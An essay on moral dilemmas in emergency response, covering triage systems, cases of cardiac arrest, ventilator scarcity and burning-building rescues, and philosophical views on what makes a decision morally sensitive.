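# Moral dilemmas in emergency response and what makes a decision morally sensitive

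## Triage, rescue and the question of which decisions are moral ones

Emergency responders, including paramedics, firefighters, rescue teams, and emergency department doctors and nurses, act first when a life is in danger. They decide quickly and with poor information, and a mistake can kill someone. Most of their decisions require only the competence to recognise a problem and deal with it. Others seem to need moral judgement as well, meaning a view about what people owe one another. Philosophers, doctors and engineers disagree about what sets those decisions apart. Much of the argument concerns triage, the sorting of patients by an agreed system to decide who gets help first, or at all, when help is short.

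### How triage works

"Triage" comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and originally meant the sorting of farm produce. *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (Iserson and Moskop, 2007) limits the medical sense to decisions that meet three conditions. First, care must be scarce, though the shortage can be as mild as a full waiting room. Triage is unnecessary when everyone can be treated at once and pointless when there is no care at all. Second, a health worker, the triage officer, must assess each patient in person, usually in a brief examination. This condition separates triage from a legislature's decisions about a health budget. Third, the officer must follow an established system, such as an algorithm or a list of criteria, instead of choosing ad hoc.

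If the officer follows a system, other people must have written it and chosen it for the setting beforehand, which Iserson and Moskop call triage planning. A nurse who sorts a patient in half a minute is applying priorities that those people set, perhaps years earlier, and they may have made most of whatever moral judgement the decision involves.

Military surgeons developed the first triage systems. Dominique-Jean Larrey, chief surgeon of Napoleon's Imperial Guard, wrote of the Russian campaign of 1812 that the dangerously wounded should come first, "without regard to rank or distinction". In 1846 the British naval surgeon John Wilson proposed that surgeons put off treating men with slight wounds and men who would probably die even with treatment. A surgical manual from the First World War described how a hospital of 300 or 400 beds might suddenly receive a thousand casualties. One urgent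 case that would take a long time might then have to wait while surgeons treated a dozen others. As Iserson and Moskop observe, this means letting some patients die who could have lived. Other planners in the same war wanted surgeons to begin with the lightly wounded, who could soon fight again. In 1943 American military doctors in North Africa likewise gave their first shipment of penicillin to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could return to duty, ahead of soldiers with infected wounds. The first systematic description of triage in civilian emergency departments dates from 1964.

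A competent orderly could have applied any of these rules, and each would have sent help to different men.

For disasters, Iserson and Moskop give the categories from the World Medical Association's *Statement on Medical Ethics in the Event of Disasters* (1994), which services around the world have adopted in some form.

| Category | Tag | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Red | People who can be saved but whose lives are in danger now; they need treatment at once or within a few hours |
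| Delayed | Yellow | People in no immediate danger who need urgent care, though not at once |
| Minimal | Green | People who need only minor treatment |
| Psychological trauma | None | People who may need reassurance, or sedation if acutely disturbed |
| Expectant | Black | People whose condition exceeds what the available resources can treat |

Field crews often use a quicker method called START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a California hospital developed for responders with little training. It takes 30 seconds or less per victim and relies on breathing, circulation and mental state.

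The "expectant" category, so called because staff expect the patient to die, causes the most distress among those who do the sorting. It includes the dead, people who could not be saved anywhere, and people whom doctors cannot save at that time and place, such as those who need complex surgery that would force a choice between them and other patients. Some in the last group would have lived on an ordinary day in an ordinary hospital. A black tag therefore depends on the supply of surgeons as well as the patient's condition, and it can change. A second helicopter, for example, may allow staff to move a patient from expectant to immediate. Field staff fear tagging a patient black by mistake, and the START protocol includes a suggestion for an extra, blue category between immediate and delayed to prevent deaths from sorting errors.

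In its 2017 revision of the statement, which it withdrew in October 2023, the World Medical Association held that a physician may leave such patients untreated to save the greatest number, and that this does not count as failing to help a person in mortal danger. The association still asked for these patients to receive pain relief and sedation, a place apart from the others and, if possible, someone to stay with them.

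Triage can mean deciding who waits for care or deciding who goes without it. Officers make the first decision in an ordinary emergency department, and usually after a multiple car crash or a large house fire, because there is eventually enough care for everybody. They make the second in a disaster, when there is not enough. The two decisions can overlap, because waiting can bring pain, complications and a worse outcome, and Iserson and Moskop warn that even routine triage can have life-and-death consequences. When the wartime surgeon made a long operation "wait", the patient might die before his turn came. But an officer who asks a man with a broken wrist to sit down expects him to see a doctor later that day, while an officer who ties on a black tag does not expect that for the patient.

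### Three cases

Some hard rescues are not triage in the strict sense, since a responder may have only one person to save or no system to follow. The three cases below cover a wider range of situations.

**Case A: the cardiac arrest.** A woman collapses in a railway station. She is unresponsive and not breathing normally. A trained responder is beside her, there is a defibrillator on the wall, and nobody else needs help. The responder has no reason to think she would refuse treatment. The adult basic life support chapter of the American Heart Association's resuscitation guidelines, *Part 7* (2025), covers what the responder should do: recognise the arrest, call for emergency help, give cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) and use the defibrillator.

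The American Heart Association's *Part 3* (2025) is a separate chapter on ethics, with frameworks for analysing difficult decisions. This separation is evidence of little more than how editors arrange a guideline, though it fits the common impression that case A needs only skill. The *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Ethics in Resuscitation* (2025) covers topics including advance care planning, the presence of family during resuscitation and the decision to stop. Case A as described raises none of these issues, but small changes to the facts would make skill alone insufficient. If the woman's husband arrived with a document in which she refused CPR, or if forty minutes had passed without a pulse, the responder would face a different decision.

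**Case B: the ventilator.** Two patients who cannot breathe unaided reach an intensive care unit at the same time, and only one ventilator is free. Each would probably survive with it and will die without it, and no other hospital can take either of them. Shortages like this became familiar during the COVID-19 pandemic. The WeCope Committee's *Statement on Ethical Triage Guidelines for COVID-19* (2020), by an international group of experts, attributed some of the deaths to a lack of staff and equipment, or of clear triage protocols. The doctor in case B needs great skill to run the ventilator, but that skill does not help her decide which patient should get it. For that, she needs a principle for choosing between patients.

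**Case C: the burning building.** A fire commander learns that one critically injured person is lying on an upper floor of a building that may soon collapse. The person will die unless a crew goes in, and the crew may die if it does.

The International Association of Fire Chiefs (IAFC) has rules for commanders in this position. In its *Extend Vigilant and Measured Risk to Protect and Rescue Savable Lives*, Gary Morris, a former Arizona fire chief, cites research by the Phoenix and Seattle fire departments in which it took 11 to 12 firefighters, and 19 to 21 minutes on average, to find a downed colleague and bring him out. He also cites laboratory tests in which some lightweight roof and floor trusses collapsed without warning six and a half minutes after flames reached them. The rescue figures come from large buildings and the collapse figure from unprotected trusses, so they do not describe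 a single fire, but they show that a rescue can take far longer than the structure allows.

A collapse in Missouri shows how short the interval can be. According to the CDC's *Career Firefighter Killed in a Structural Collapse While Conducting Fire Attack* (2025), an investigation by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, two firefighters entered a derelict house at about 11:48 on 13 January 2022 to attack the fire and search for victims. By 11:52 part of the structure had collapsed and trapped one of them, a 33-year-old man. Colleagues took about 45 minutes to reach him, by which time he was dead. The house had been abandoned for years, and one caller reporting the fire had said it looked vacant, so the crew had weaker grounds for going in than the commander has in case C. The investigators listed staffing, the training of acting officers, situational awareness, risk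 assessment, radio procedures and the state of the building as contributing factors, all of which are matters of competence, organisation or circumstance.

But competence does not entirely settle case C. Since 1986 the Phoenix department has used a rule, reproduced in Fire Engineering's *Rules of Engagement*, that crews may risk their lives "a lot, in a calculated manner" for lives that can be saved, a little for property that can be saved, and not at all for what is already lost. The companion rule for commanders, in IAFC's *Rules of Engagement for Incident Commanders*, is likewise to risk no firefighter for a life that cannot be saved. These rules settle the easy cases but do not define how much "a lot" is. In *Fire Fighting Ethics*, a master's thesis based partly on interviews with Dutch fire professionals, van der Molen (2010) accepts that nobody can expect rescuers to save lives whatever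 the risk, but finds it difficult to say where the limit lies, or why.

### Life and death without a moral question

All three decisions are consequential, in that the outcome matters enormously to someone. But not all of them seem to be morally sensitive, that is, to call for moral judgement on top of technical skill. Being consequential therefore seems to be different from being morally sensitive.

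Suppose that each person deciding had all the skill and information that anyone could have. In case A, there would be nothing left to decide. In case B, the doctor would know exactly what the ventilator would do for each patient, but would still have to choose. Case C is somewhere in between. A commander who knew whether the building would stand for another hour or fall in five minutes would know whether to send the crew in, but commanders know only the odds. Even if this commander knew the odds exactly, say an even chance of saving the victim and a one in twenty chance of losing four firefighters, he would still have to decide whether he may ask people to take that risk.

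The test is rough, and a fair objection is that case A is a moral decision that happens to be easy. The responder acts on the moral rule that one helps a dying stranger, which is so widely accepted that nobody notices it. The rule does come from morality, but she doesn't need to weigh it afresh. That makes her decision routine, meaning that competent people can settle it by skill or by an accepted rule, whatever the stakes.

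### Two meanings of moral sensitivity

"Moral sensitivity" has two meanings, and writers on emergencies switch between them. Psychologists and educators generally mean a person's ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024) belongs to this tradition, which has produced tests and surveys for scientists, managers and hospital nurses, among others. Engineers who build machines for rescue work tend to mean a property of the situation. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) asked 54 people to rate firefighting decisions on a seven-point scale from "not morally sensitive" to "extremely morally sensitive". One decision was whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically injured victim (case C). The ratings apply to the decision and don't directly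 measure how perceptive any particular commander is.

People do not always recognise which decisions are morally sensitive. A tired doctor may give the last ventilator to whichever patient is nearer the door without noticing that she has chosen between two lives. An anxious trainee may agonise over case A, which is not a morally sensitive decision. Because "morally sensitive" can describe either a decision or a person, it is clearer to keep the term for decisions and to speak of a person's ability to recognise them.

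### Four views and what depends on them

There are four main views of what makes a decision morally sensitive. The first is that a decision is morally sensitive when it can affect somebody else's welfare, rights or values, which is roughly the definition that Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) adopt in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*. The second is that a decision is morally sensitive when the person deciding has obligations that she cannot all meet. The third is that it is morally sensitive when separate people each have a claim to help and some of those claims must fail. The fourth is that ordinary protocols contain hidden value judgements, so a decision may be morally sensitive even when everyone involved thinks it is technical.

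These views differ on case A. Judged by its stakes, the decision is as sensitive as a decision can be, but it involves no conflict of obligations, and nobody else needs the defibrillator. Case B involves competing claims, and also a conflict of obligations if the doctor has a duty to each patient. Case C has only one victim, so anyone who thinks in terms of competing claims has to count the firefighters' own claim not to die.

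Which decisions count as moral ones affects how people should be trained. A fire service can drill people for case A, but drills alone will not prepare a doctor for case B. Iserson and Moskop argue that triage officers who do not understand the ethical basis of their system may hesitate, and that doing nothing is often the worst choice in an emergency. The question also affects who should write the protocols. If sorting patients is purely technical, clinicians can write the rules by themselves, including the crisis standards that hospitals adopt for extreme shortages. Iserson and Moskop think it is not purely technical, and want representatives of the public and ethicists to help with the planning.

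Designers of human-machine teams now face the question of which decisions are moral ones. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) describes teams in which a machine handles the non-moral tasks until a human sees a moral issue and takes over, for instance when a drone comes upon civilians. Verhagen and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a firefighting robot should identify morally sensitive situations, pass those decisions to its human operator and make the rest itself. This requires someone to set the threshold at which a situation counts as morally sensitive. In a 2025 experiment by Verhagen and colleagues, 72 people worked with two simulated firefighting agents that differed only in how high the predicted sensitivity had to be before they handed over a decision. The agent with the lower threshold left about 71 per cent of the decisions to the humans,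 and the agent with the higher threshold left about 19 per cent.

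## The view that a decision is moral when other people's welfare or rights are at stake

On the first view, a decision is morally sensitive when it can affect someone else's welfare, rights or values. A paramedic can check whether she faces a moral decision by asking who will be better or worse off because of it. If nobody will be, she can treat the decision as purely technical. Psychologists have used similar words since the 1980s, but to describe a person's ability rather than a type of decision.

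### Rest's four components of moral action

The psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components: moral sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character (Jordan, 2007, *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*). Travellers who leave the woman in case A to die could be failing at any of the four. One assumes she is drunk and asleep and doesn't notice that she needs help, which is a failure of sensitivity. Another sees that she is dying but wrongly judges that a stranger ought not to touch her. A third knows he should help but cares more about catching his train, which is a failure of motivation. A fourth starts chest compressions but gives up when his arms tire, which Rest would call a failure of character.

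In 1985 Bebeau, Rest and Yamoor defined sensitivity as an awareness that what one does or might do "can affect the welfare of someone else". They were describing an ability, but their definition also implies that a decision is morally sensitive when someone else's welfare is at stake. Later psychologists widened the definition beyond welfare. In 2000 Erwin, who studied the supervisors of counsellors, added that an act may violate a moral principle.

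People must notice a moral issue before they can judge it, but they may discover a second issue while weighing the first. Rest and his colleagues wrote in 1999 that the components feed back into one another. Jordan also reports only a moderate relation between people's sensitivity and the quality of their moral judgement, so a person who reasons well about a dilemma on paper may miss one at work.

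### How psychologists measure the ability to notice

Jordan considers the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test one of the oldest and most rigorous tests of ethical sensitivity. Dental students observe a professional interaction, take over the dentist's role and explain what they would recommend and why. Scorers look for signs that the student has noticed issues such as what the patient can afford or whether he understands his condition. Scorers agreed closely (a correlation of 0.87), and third-year students did better than first-years. However, the students were already looking for ethical issues because they knew the test concerned professional ethics, whereas a nurse in a crowded emergency department has no such warning.

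In a 1990 study that Jordan also reviews, Hebert and colleagues asked medical students in their first three years to list every ethical issue in a case. The number of technical medical points in their answers rose from year to year, while the number of ethical issues peaked in the second year. The ability to notice moral issues does not seem to grow automatically with clinical knowledge.

*Moral sensitivity as a personal and work attribute of emergency care nurses* (Ferraz, Dalla Nora and colleagues, 2024) reports an online survey of 422 nurses in Brazilian emergency services, conducted between February and June 2022. The nurses rated their agreement, on a scale of 1 to 7, with 19 statements about building trust with patients, finding moral meaning in one's actions, experiencing moral conflict, and confidence in professional knowledge. Nurses with at least 16 years in emergency care scored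 roughly 0.4 to 0.5 of a point higher than those with up to five years on everything except professional knowledge. The effect was small, with length of experience accounting for only 1.6 per cent of the variation between nurses across the whole questionnaire.

The researchers recruited through social networks and professional contacts, so their sample may not represent Brazil's emergency nurses. They also surveyed each nurse only once, so they cannot tell whether experience makes nurses more sensitive or whether the less sensitive ones leave the job. A bigger problem is that the nurses rated themselves. Nobody showed them a case containing a moral issue and checked whether they noticed it, and a nurse who regularly overlooks such issues has no way of knowing that she deserves a low score. Narvaez (2017), who worked with Rest on his model, describes experts in moral sensitivity as people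 who read a moral situation quickly and accurately, an ability that this kind of questionnaire cannot measure.

Tests built on cases come closer to measuring moral sensitivity, but someone has to decide beforehand which issues each case contains. For the dental test, experts chose the issues with the profession's code of ethics in mind. A student's score therefore measures how well she recognizes the issues the experts chose. It cannot establish which decisions are moral, because the testers had to decide that before they could score anyone.

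### Jones's six factors of moral intensity

Under Rest's definition, a decision is either moral or not, depending on whether somebody else's welfare is at stake. Jones (1991), writing about business in *Ethical Decision Making by Individuals in Organizations*, proposed a matter of degree instead, which he called moral intensity. *Putting the Pieces Back Together* (Moores, Smith and Limayem, 2018) explains his objection that nobody could use the existing models to tell a grave wrong, such as releasing a dangerous product, from a trivial one, such as pilfering office supplies.

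Moral intensity is the strength of the moral imperative in a situation, and Jones traced it to six features of the issue itself. The table follows the definitions in Morris and McDonald's (2013) *The Role of Moral Intensity in Moral Judgments* and applies each feature to cases A and C.

| Factor | What raises intensity | Case A: the cardiac arrest | Case C: the burning building |
|---|---|---|---|
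| Magnitude of consequences | More harm or benefit in total | High: one life | High: the victim's life and the lives of the crew |
| Social consensus | Wider agreement that an act is good or evil | High: almost everyone agrees that the responder should help | Lower: people disagree about how much risk a crew should take |
| Probability of effect | A greater likelihood that the act will happen and have the expected consequences | High if she does nothing, since the woman will die; less certain if she gives CPR | High if no crew goes in, since the victim will die; uncertain for both victim and crew if one does |
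| Temporal immediacy | A shorter time between the act and its consequences | High: minutes | High: minutes |
| Proximity | A decider who can identify more closely with the people affected | Fairly high: a stranger, but lying in front of her | High for the crew, whom the commander knows; lower for a victim he cannot see |
| Concentration of effect | Effects that fall on fewer people | High: one person | High: one victim and a small crew |

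Case A scores at or near the top on every factor. Case C has more lives at stake but scores lower on consensus. Jones did not specify how to combine the six factors, so there is no exact ranking, but case C is more intense than case A only if magnitude outweighs everything else.

The evidence for the six factors is uneven. Morris and McDonald gave 182 students stories about a bribe, the dumping of solvents and a bookshop that promises a delivery it may not be able to make, and varied two factors in each story. Perceived consensus and perceived magnitude affected the students' judgements most. Kusyk and Schwartz (2025), in *Moral Intensity*, reached a similar result from 125 empirical papers. Only magnitude and consensus had a consistent positive association with the stages of ethical decision-making, from awareness to behaviour, and proximity had only a weak one. These findings may not carry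 over to rescue work, because a late book delivery is very different from a burning building.

### The case for the view

A responder can apply this view without any moral philosophy by asking whether her actions could leave someone else better or worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, moralities differ over purity, authority and loyalty, but all of them include a concern to limit harm to at least some people. Crews and patients with very different beliefs could therefore accept this view as a starting point.

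The view's other advantage is that people who apply it are more likely to mistake a technical decision for a moral one than the reverse. For a nurse, that mistake usually means only a moment of unnecessary thought. If she instead mistakes a moral decision for a technical one, she gives the moral issue no weight, and skill in moral reasoning cannot help her because she never begins to reason.

Jordan's example is the Ford Pinto of the 1970s, whose petrol tank could rupture in rear-end collisions at more than 30 miles per hour. A Ford recall coordinator looked at photographs of a burnt-out Pinto in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for people had kept him awake at night when he started the job, but that considering their lives had become "a fairly removed, dispassionate process". Emergency staff, who see far more deaths than car company employees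 do, could become detached in the same way.

The evidence that noticing a moral issue matters as a separate step is less clear than this account implies. Moores and colleagues found that moral recognition was not significant once they took moral intensity into account, although intensity strongly triggered judgement. People may respond to a grave situation without first labelling it as moral. False alarms can also do harm in an emergency, where a responder who stops to deliberate over every decision may lose the patient.

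### The objection that almost everything counts

This view would also very often wrongly classify decisions as moral. Lander University's *What is a Moral Issue?*, a page of teaching notes, uses a similar working definition, that a moral issue is any issue with the potential to help or harm someone, including oneself. Lander University accepts that very few human decisions then fall outside morality, and finds it difficult to imagine one.

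Rest's definition leaves out effects on oneself, but this excludes few decisions in an emergency, where the purpose of the work is to affect other people. An ambulance driver's choice of route, a paramedic's choice of arm for a drip, and a firefighter's choice of which hose to unroll first could each change somebody's chance of living. Case A also meets the definition, as does each step within it, including placing the defibrillator pads. If nearly all of a paramedic's decisions are morally sensitive, the term doesn't help her find the ones that need more than skill. Likewise, a robot that handed over every decision affecting someone's welfare would hand over nearly all its decisions.

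If it is limited to welfare, the view also leaves out some moral decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that harm to others cannot distinguish moral judgements from other judgements, because many people condemn acts that harm nobody, such as burning a flag. In emergency medicine, a crew might practise a procedure on a patient who has just died. If the family never finds out, it is hard to say whose welfare has suffered, yet many people would object. Adding rights and values to the definition covers this case but makes the definition even broader, since almost any act involves something that somebody values.

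### Whether degrees of sensitivity solve the problem

A defender of the view can reply that sensitivity comes in degrees, and that only decisions above a certain threshold count as morally sensitive. This threshold would exclude the driver's and the firefighter's choices on an ordinary call, because their effects on anyone are low in magnitude and probability. Jones wanted to separate grave issues from trivial ones, and his factors do that well.

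They are much worse at separating case A from case C. A threshold low enough to include the burning building will almost certainly include the cardiac arrest. Consensus makes the problem worse, because Jones counts agreement that an act is wrong as raising its intensity. Case A scores higher on consensus than case C, since almost everyone agrees that it would be wrong to leave the woman in the station to die, while people disagree about whether the commander should send a crew in. Yet that disagreement is a large part of what makes his decision hard, and researchers who treat disagreement among experts as a sign of difficulty would count it toward case C.

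Jones had a good reason for his choice, since he wanted to explain how people in organisations come to recognise a moral issue and act on it. A manager who knows that everyone condemns bribery is more likely to see a bribe as wrong and refuse it. Morris and McDonald begin their paper with a rescue that illustrates what Jones was measuring. During the Los Angeles riots of 1992, four onlookers saved a truck driver, Reginald Denny, from being beaten to death. After hearing one of them testify, an editorial writer concluded that the man had assumed a moral imperative "that would be obvious to everybody". The rescue took courage, but the rescuers did not need to work out whether Denny's life was worth saving. Moral intensity is high in such a case because what morality requires is so clear, which also means that the case calls for little moral judgement.

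Dropping consensus from the list would not help much, because case A also scores high on the other five factors. It would also remove one of the two factors with the most consistent evidence. Reversing consensus, so that disagreement raised the score, would rank case C highest, but then the stakes would no longer be what makes a decision morally sensitive.

The cases also differ in who bears the risk, which adding up the stakes leaves out. Suppose again that the commander has an even chance of saving the victim and a one in twenty chance of losing four firefighters. Sending the crew in would then save 0.5 lives on average and lose 0.2, a net gain of 0.3. If CPR and the defibrillator gave the woman in the station a 30 per cent chance of survival, and she would otherwise certainly die, the expected gain in case A would also be 0.3 lives, but only the commander has to ask other people to risk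 their lives.

A defender of this view can still insist that case A is a moral decision, only an easy one. That is consistent, but the view then no longer picks out the decisions that call for moral judgement as well as skill. It works better as a first check. A responder can usually treat a decision as technical if nobody else's welfare, rights or values are at stake, but otherwise she needs a further test.

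One definition in Jordan's review contains such a test. Writing in 2000 about people who gather information on business competitors, Butterfield, Trevino and Weaver counted a decision as moral only if it could affect people's interests "in a fashion that may conflict with one or more ethical standards". Giving CPR in case A greatly affects the woman but conflicts with no such standard, so the definition excludes it. It includes case C, because the commander may fail the victim by holding the crew back or fail the crew by sending them in.

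## The view that a decision is moral when obligations conflict and no option is clean

On the second view, a decision is morally sensitive when obligations conflict, whatever the stakes. Suppose a paramedic promises a frightened old man that she will stay with him until his daughter arrives, and a colleague then asks for help with a patient who is in pain but not in danger. No life depends on her choice, but her decision is morally sensitive because she has to break her promise or leave someone in pain. In case A, a woman's life depends on the responder, but the decision is not morally sensitive on this view because the responder has only one obligation and can meet it.

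### Nussbaum's obvious question and tragic question

In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) writes that every choice raises "the obvious question" of what to do, and some also raise "the tragic question" of whether any of the alternatives is "free from serious moral wrongdoing". In *Martha Nussbaum*, an interview with Bill Moyers, she gives the example of Agamemnon, the king in Aeschylus's play. His fleet cannot sail to Troy because the wind has dropped, and he learns that the gods want him to sacrifice his daughter. His commitments to his army and to his child are both legitimate, and nothing he can do is free of wrongdoing.

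Case A raises no tragic question, because giving CPR wrongs nobody. In case B, the doctor must leave untreated a patient she is responsible for. Case C may also be tragic. If the commander holds the crew back, he abandons someone the fire service exists to save, but if he sends them in, people whose safety is his responsibility may die. Whether the case is tragic depends on whether he owes the victim a rescue at that level of risk. If the building were certain to fall within a minute, few people would say he wronged the victim by keeping the crew outside.

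Nussbaum criticizes cost-benefit analysis because, although it helps answer the obvious question, it can lead people to think there is no tragic question to ask. The expected gain of 0.3 lives, for example, gives the commander a reason to order the rescue, but he cannot use it to judge whether he would wrong the firefighters who might die. She thinks the tragic question is worth asking because it leads people to consider how to arrange society so that fewer of them face such choices. For case B, that might mean buying more ventilators or agreeing beforehand to share them between hospitals, though asking the question does not help the doctor choose between her two patients.

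### What counts as a strict dilemma

"Dilemma" has a narrower meaning in philosophy than in everyday speech, where it often means any hard choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, a person faces a genuine dilemma when she ought to do each of two things, can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. In an example from Plato, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind and wants it back. The borrower has a duty to return it and a duty to prevent harm, but this is not a genuine dilemma because preventing harm is clearly more important.

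Ignorance does not create a strict dilemma either, because there may be a right answer that the person cannot discover. Case C is a strict dilemma only if the commander would still have undefeated duties to both the victim and the crew if he knew the odds.

A different doubt about case B is whether the doctor has an obligation to save each patient at all. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, says that choosing among equally needy people is not a dilemma if none of them has a particular claim on one's help. A passer-by who can pull only one of two strangers from a river does nothing wrong by leaving the other. But a doctor on duty has obligations to her patients because of her job, much as a lifeguard must save swimmers whom other people on the beach may leave to him. It is unclear, though, whether a lifeguard's duty is to save every swimmer or to save as many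 as he can. If a doctor's duty is only to save as many patients as she can, she can meet it in case B.

### The argument that strict dilemmas are impossible

Kant, Mill and the British philosopher W. D. Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory could not produce strict dilemmas. Philosophers have seriously challenged that assumption only in the last sixty years or so. Ruth Barcan Marcus was one of them, and Greenspan (1983) illustrates her position with an example very close to case B: a doctor has two patients who need him equally, and the moral code requires him to save each, although he cannot save both. His problem is therefore not uncertainty about which patient to save.

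Opponents answer that this description leads to a contradiction. In case B the argument runs as follows.

1. The doctor ought to ventilate the first patient.
2. She ought to ventilate the second patient.
3. She cannot ventilate both.
4. If a person ought to do one thing and ought to do another, she ought to do both. (Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.)
5. So the doctor ought to ventilate both patients. (From 1, 2 and 4.)
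6. If a person ought to do something, she can do it. ("Ought implies can.")
7. So the doctor can ventilate both patients. (From 5 and 6.)

Line 7 contradicts line 3. Line 3 is a fact about the hospital's equipment, so the mistake must be in the agglomeration principle, in "ought implies can", or in the claim that the doctor has both obligations.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams considered ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory. In 1965 he argued against agglomeration, the principle that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. On his view, a doctor who can ventilate only one of two patients ought to ventilate each of them but has no obligation to ventilate both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, agrees with Williams about moral conflict but finds this solution too crude, because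 it rejects every use of the principle. A paramedic who ought to give a patient oxygen and ought to warn the hospital surely ought to do both. Beirlaen instead makes agglomeration depend on "ought implies can", so that obligations combine only when the person can meet them together, as the paramedic can and the doctor cannot.

Other defenders of dilemmas, including E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, kept agglomeration and gave up "ought implies can". On their account, the doctor ought to ventilate both patients and fails through no fault of her own. Similarly, someone who has lost all his money still owes what he borrowed.

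Opponents keep both principles and deny that the doctor has both obligations. Earl Conee, whom Sayre-McCord quotes, called the idea that two absolute obligations might conflict "absolutely, unconditionally, and not merely prima facie incredible". Alan Donagan thought that moral rules hold without exception but contain unstated conditions. A rule to ventilate every patient who needs it might apply only when nobody with an equal need is already using the machine. Donagan accepted that people can create dilemmas through their own wrongdoing. For example, a paramedic who promises each of two trapped drivers that she will stay with him until he is free cannot keep both promises. Thomas Hill replies that morality must still guide what she does now, however she got into the situation.

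Marcus pointed out that a moral code can produce conflicts without being inconsistent. She counts rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance. A duty to ventilate each patient meets this definition because a hospital could have enough ventilators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this is no comfort to somebody who faces the conflict in the actual world. That is true, but Marcus's possible world is useful to hospital planners, since it is roughly what Nussbaum wants them to work towards.

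A second argument against moral dilemmas uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can", so rejecting those principles does not answer it. It relies on the principles that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden, and that a person who ought to do something also ought to do whatever necessarily comes with it. Ventilating the second patient necessarily leaves the first without a ventilator. If the doctor ought to ventilate each patient, then ventilating the first is both obligatory and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers these principles harder to give up than the ones in the first argument. Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the principle about what necessarily comes with an obligation. They could say that fulfilling the doctor's duty to one patient leaves the other untreated, but that she has no duty to leave him untreated.

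Each argument shows that a set of plausible claims cannot all be true, but not which claim is false, so neither proves that dilemmas are impossible. Unless defenders of dilemmas can give a reason to reject one of the principles without assuming that dilemmas exist, the dispute is a stand-off.

### Identical victims and options that cannot be ranked

Ranking obligations, as fire services do when they put lives ahead of property, can avoid some conflicts but not all. Ross doubted that a fixed ranking could work, since keeping an important promise may matter more than preventing a slight harm but less than preventing a grave one. Even a perfect ranking would not help in case B, because the conflict there comes from a single duty. The best-known example of such a conflict is in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children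 will die, and tells her that both will die if she refuses.

Opponents of dilemmas reply that the person in such a case has only one obligation, which is to satisfy one of the competing requirements or the other. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, argues for this while accepting that some conflicts have no solution. On this view, the doctor in case B ought to ventilate one patient or the other, and she meets that obligation whichever she picks, perhaps by lot. People already think this way about charity. Someone who can afford only one donation does not fail morally by leaving out other good causes.

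This seems to describe case B better. Hardly anyone would blame a doctor who connected one patient and did everything else she could for the other. Sayre-McCord uses "wrong" for conduct that warrants blame or guilt, and if Nussbaum means the word in that sense in her question, the doctor has an option that isn't wrong.

The either/or answer is less convincing when every option involves doing something that morality normally forbids. Sophie has to condemn a child. A doctor would be closer to Sophie's position if two patients were already on ventilators, the power was failing, and the doctor had to disconnect one to keep the other alive. "She ought to disconnect one or the other" is much harder to accept than "she ought to connect one or the other", although one patient survives in both cases.

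Case C is not symmetrical, because the commander's duties to the victim and to the crew are of different kinds. Sayre-McCord describes the argument that duties come from different sources, such as family and country, and may not be comparable on a single scale. Mill thought there had to be a single standard, since otherwise people would need a further principle to settle conflicts.

Options that nobody can rank are different from options that are equally good. If sending the crew in and holding them back were equally good, even a small change, such as raising the victim's chance of survival from 50 to 51 per cent, should make it right to send them. If the commander still has no reason to prefer one option after that change, the two were never equal. This would not prove that he faces a strict dilemma, since both options might be permissible. But he could not settle the decision by skill or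 calculation, so it would still call for moral judgement.

### What may still be owed after the best choice

Philosophers use "moral remainder" for what a person still owes or rightly regrets after taking the best available option. Williams and Marcus treated it as evidence for strict dilemmas. Nair (2015) summarizes the argument in *Moral dilemmas*. Guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted differently. In some difficult choices, guilt is appropriate whatever she does, so whatever she does, she ought to have acted differently. The commander in case C might feel equally guilty whether he held the crew back and the victim died or sent them in and they died.

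The argument is weak because it relies on guilt, which, unlike regret, involves a belief that one has done wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Edmund Santurri's example of an army medic who, to save a soldier's life, must amputate his leg with too little anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she causes, but she has no reason to think that she did wrong. Insisting that the commander should feel guilt assumes that he did wrong, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

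Fives (2024) finds a related gap in Williams's position, which does not fully explain why a person should regret not acting on a reason that was outweighed by a stronger one. One possible explanation in rescue work is that the outweighed reason usually concerned a particular person, who still needs help after the decision.

However, moral remainder does not depend on strict dilemmas. Ross thought someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to whoever they let down. Sayre-McCord accepts that people can owe an apology for disappointing a legitimate expectation even when they acted rightly. In case B, a doctor who chose correctly would still owe the other patient relief from breathlessness, and his family an explanation. The comfort the World Medical Association wanted for patients in the expectant category can be understood the same way. A commander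 who rightly held his crew back would owe the victim's family an honest account of why.

If moral remainder made a decision morally sensitive, though, the view would again include decisions that need only skill. The army medic leaves a remainder, but she has no doubt that she should amputate. If the responder in case A misses her son's school play because she stops to give CPR, she owes him an apology, but she does not have to weigh the play against the woman's life. The view is more useful if it is limited to conflicts in which competent people cannot readily tell which obligation should take priority, whether or not those conflicts are strict dilemmas.

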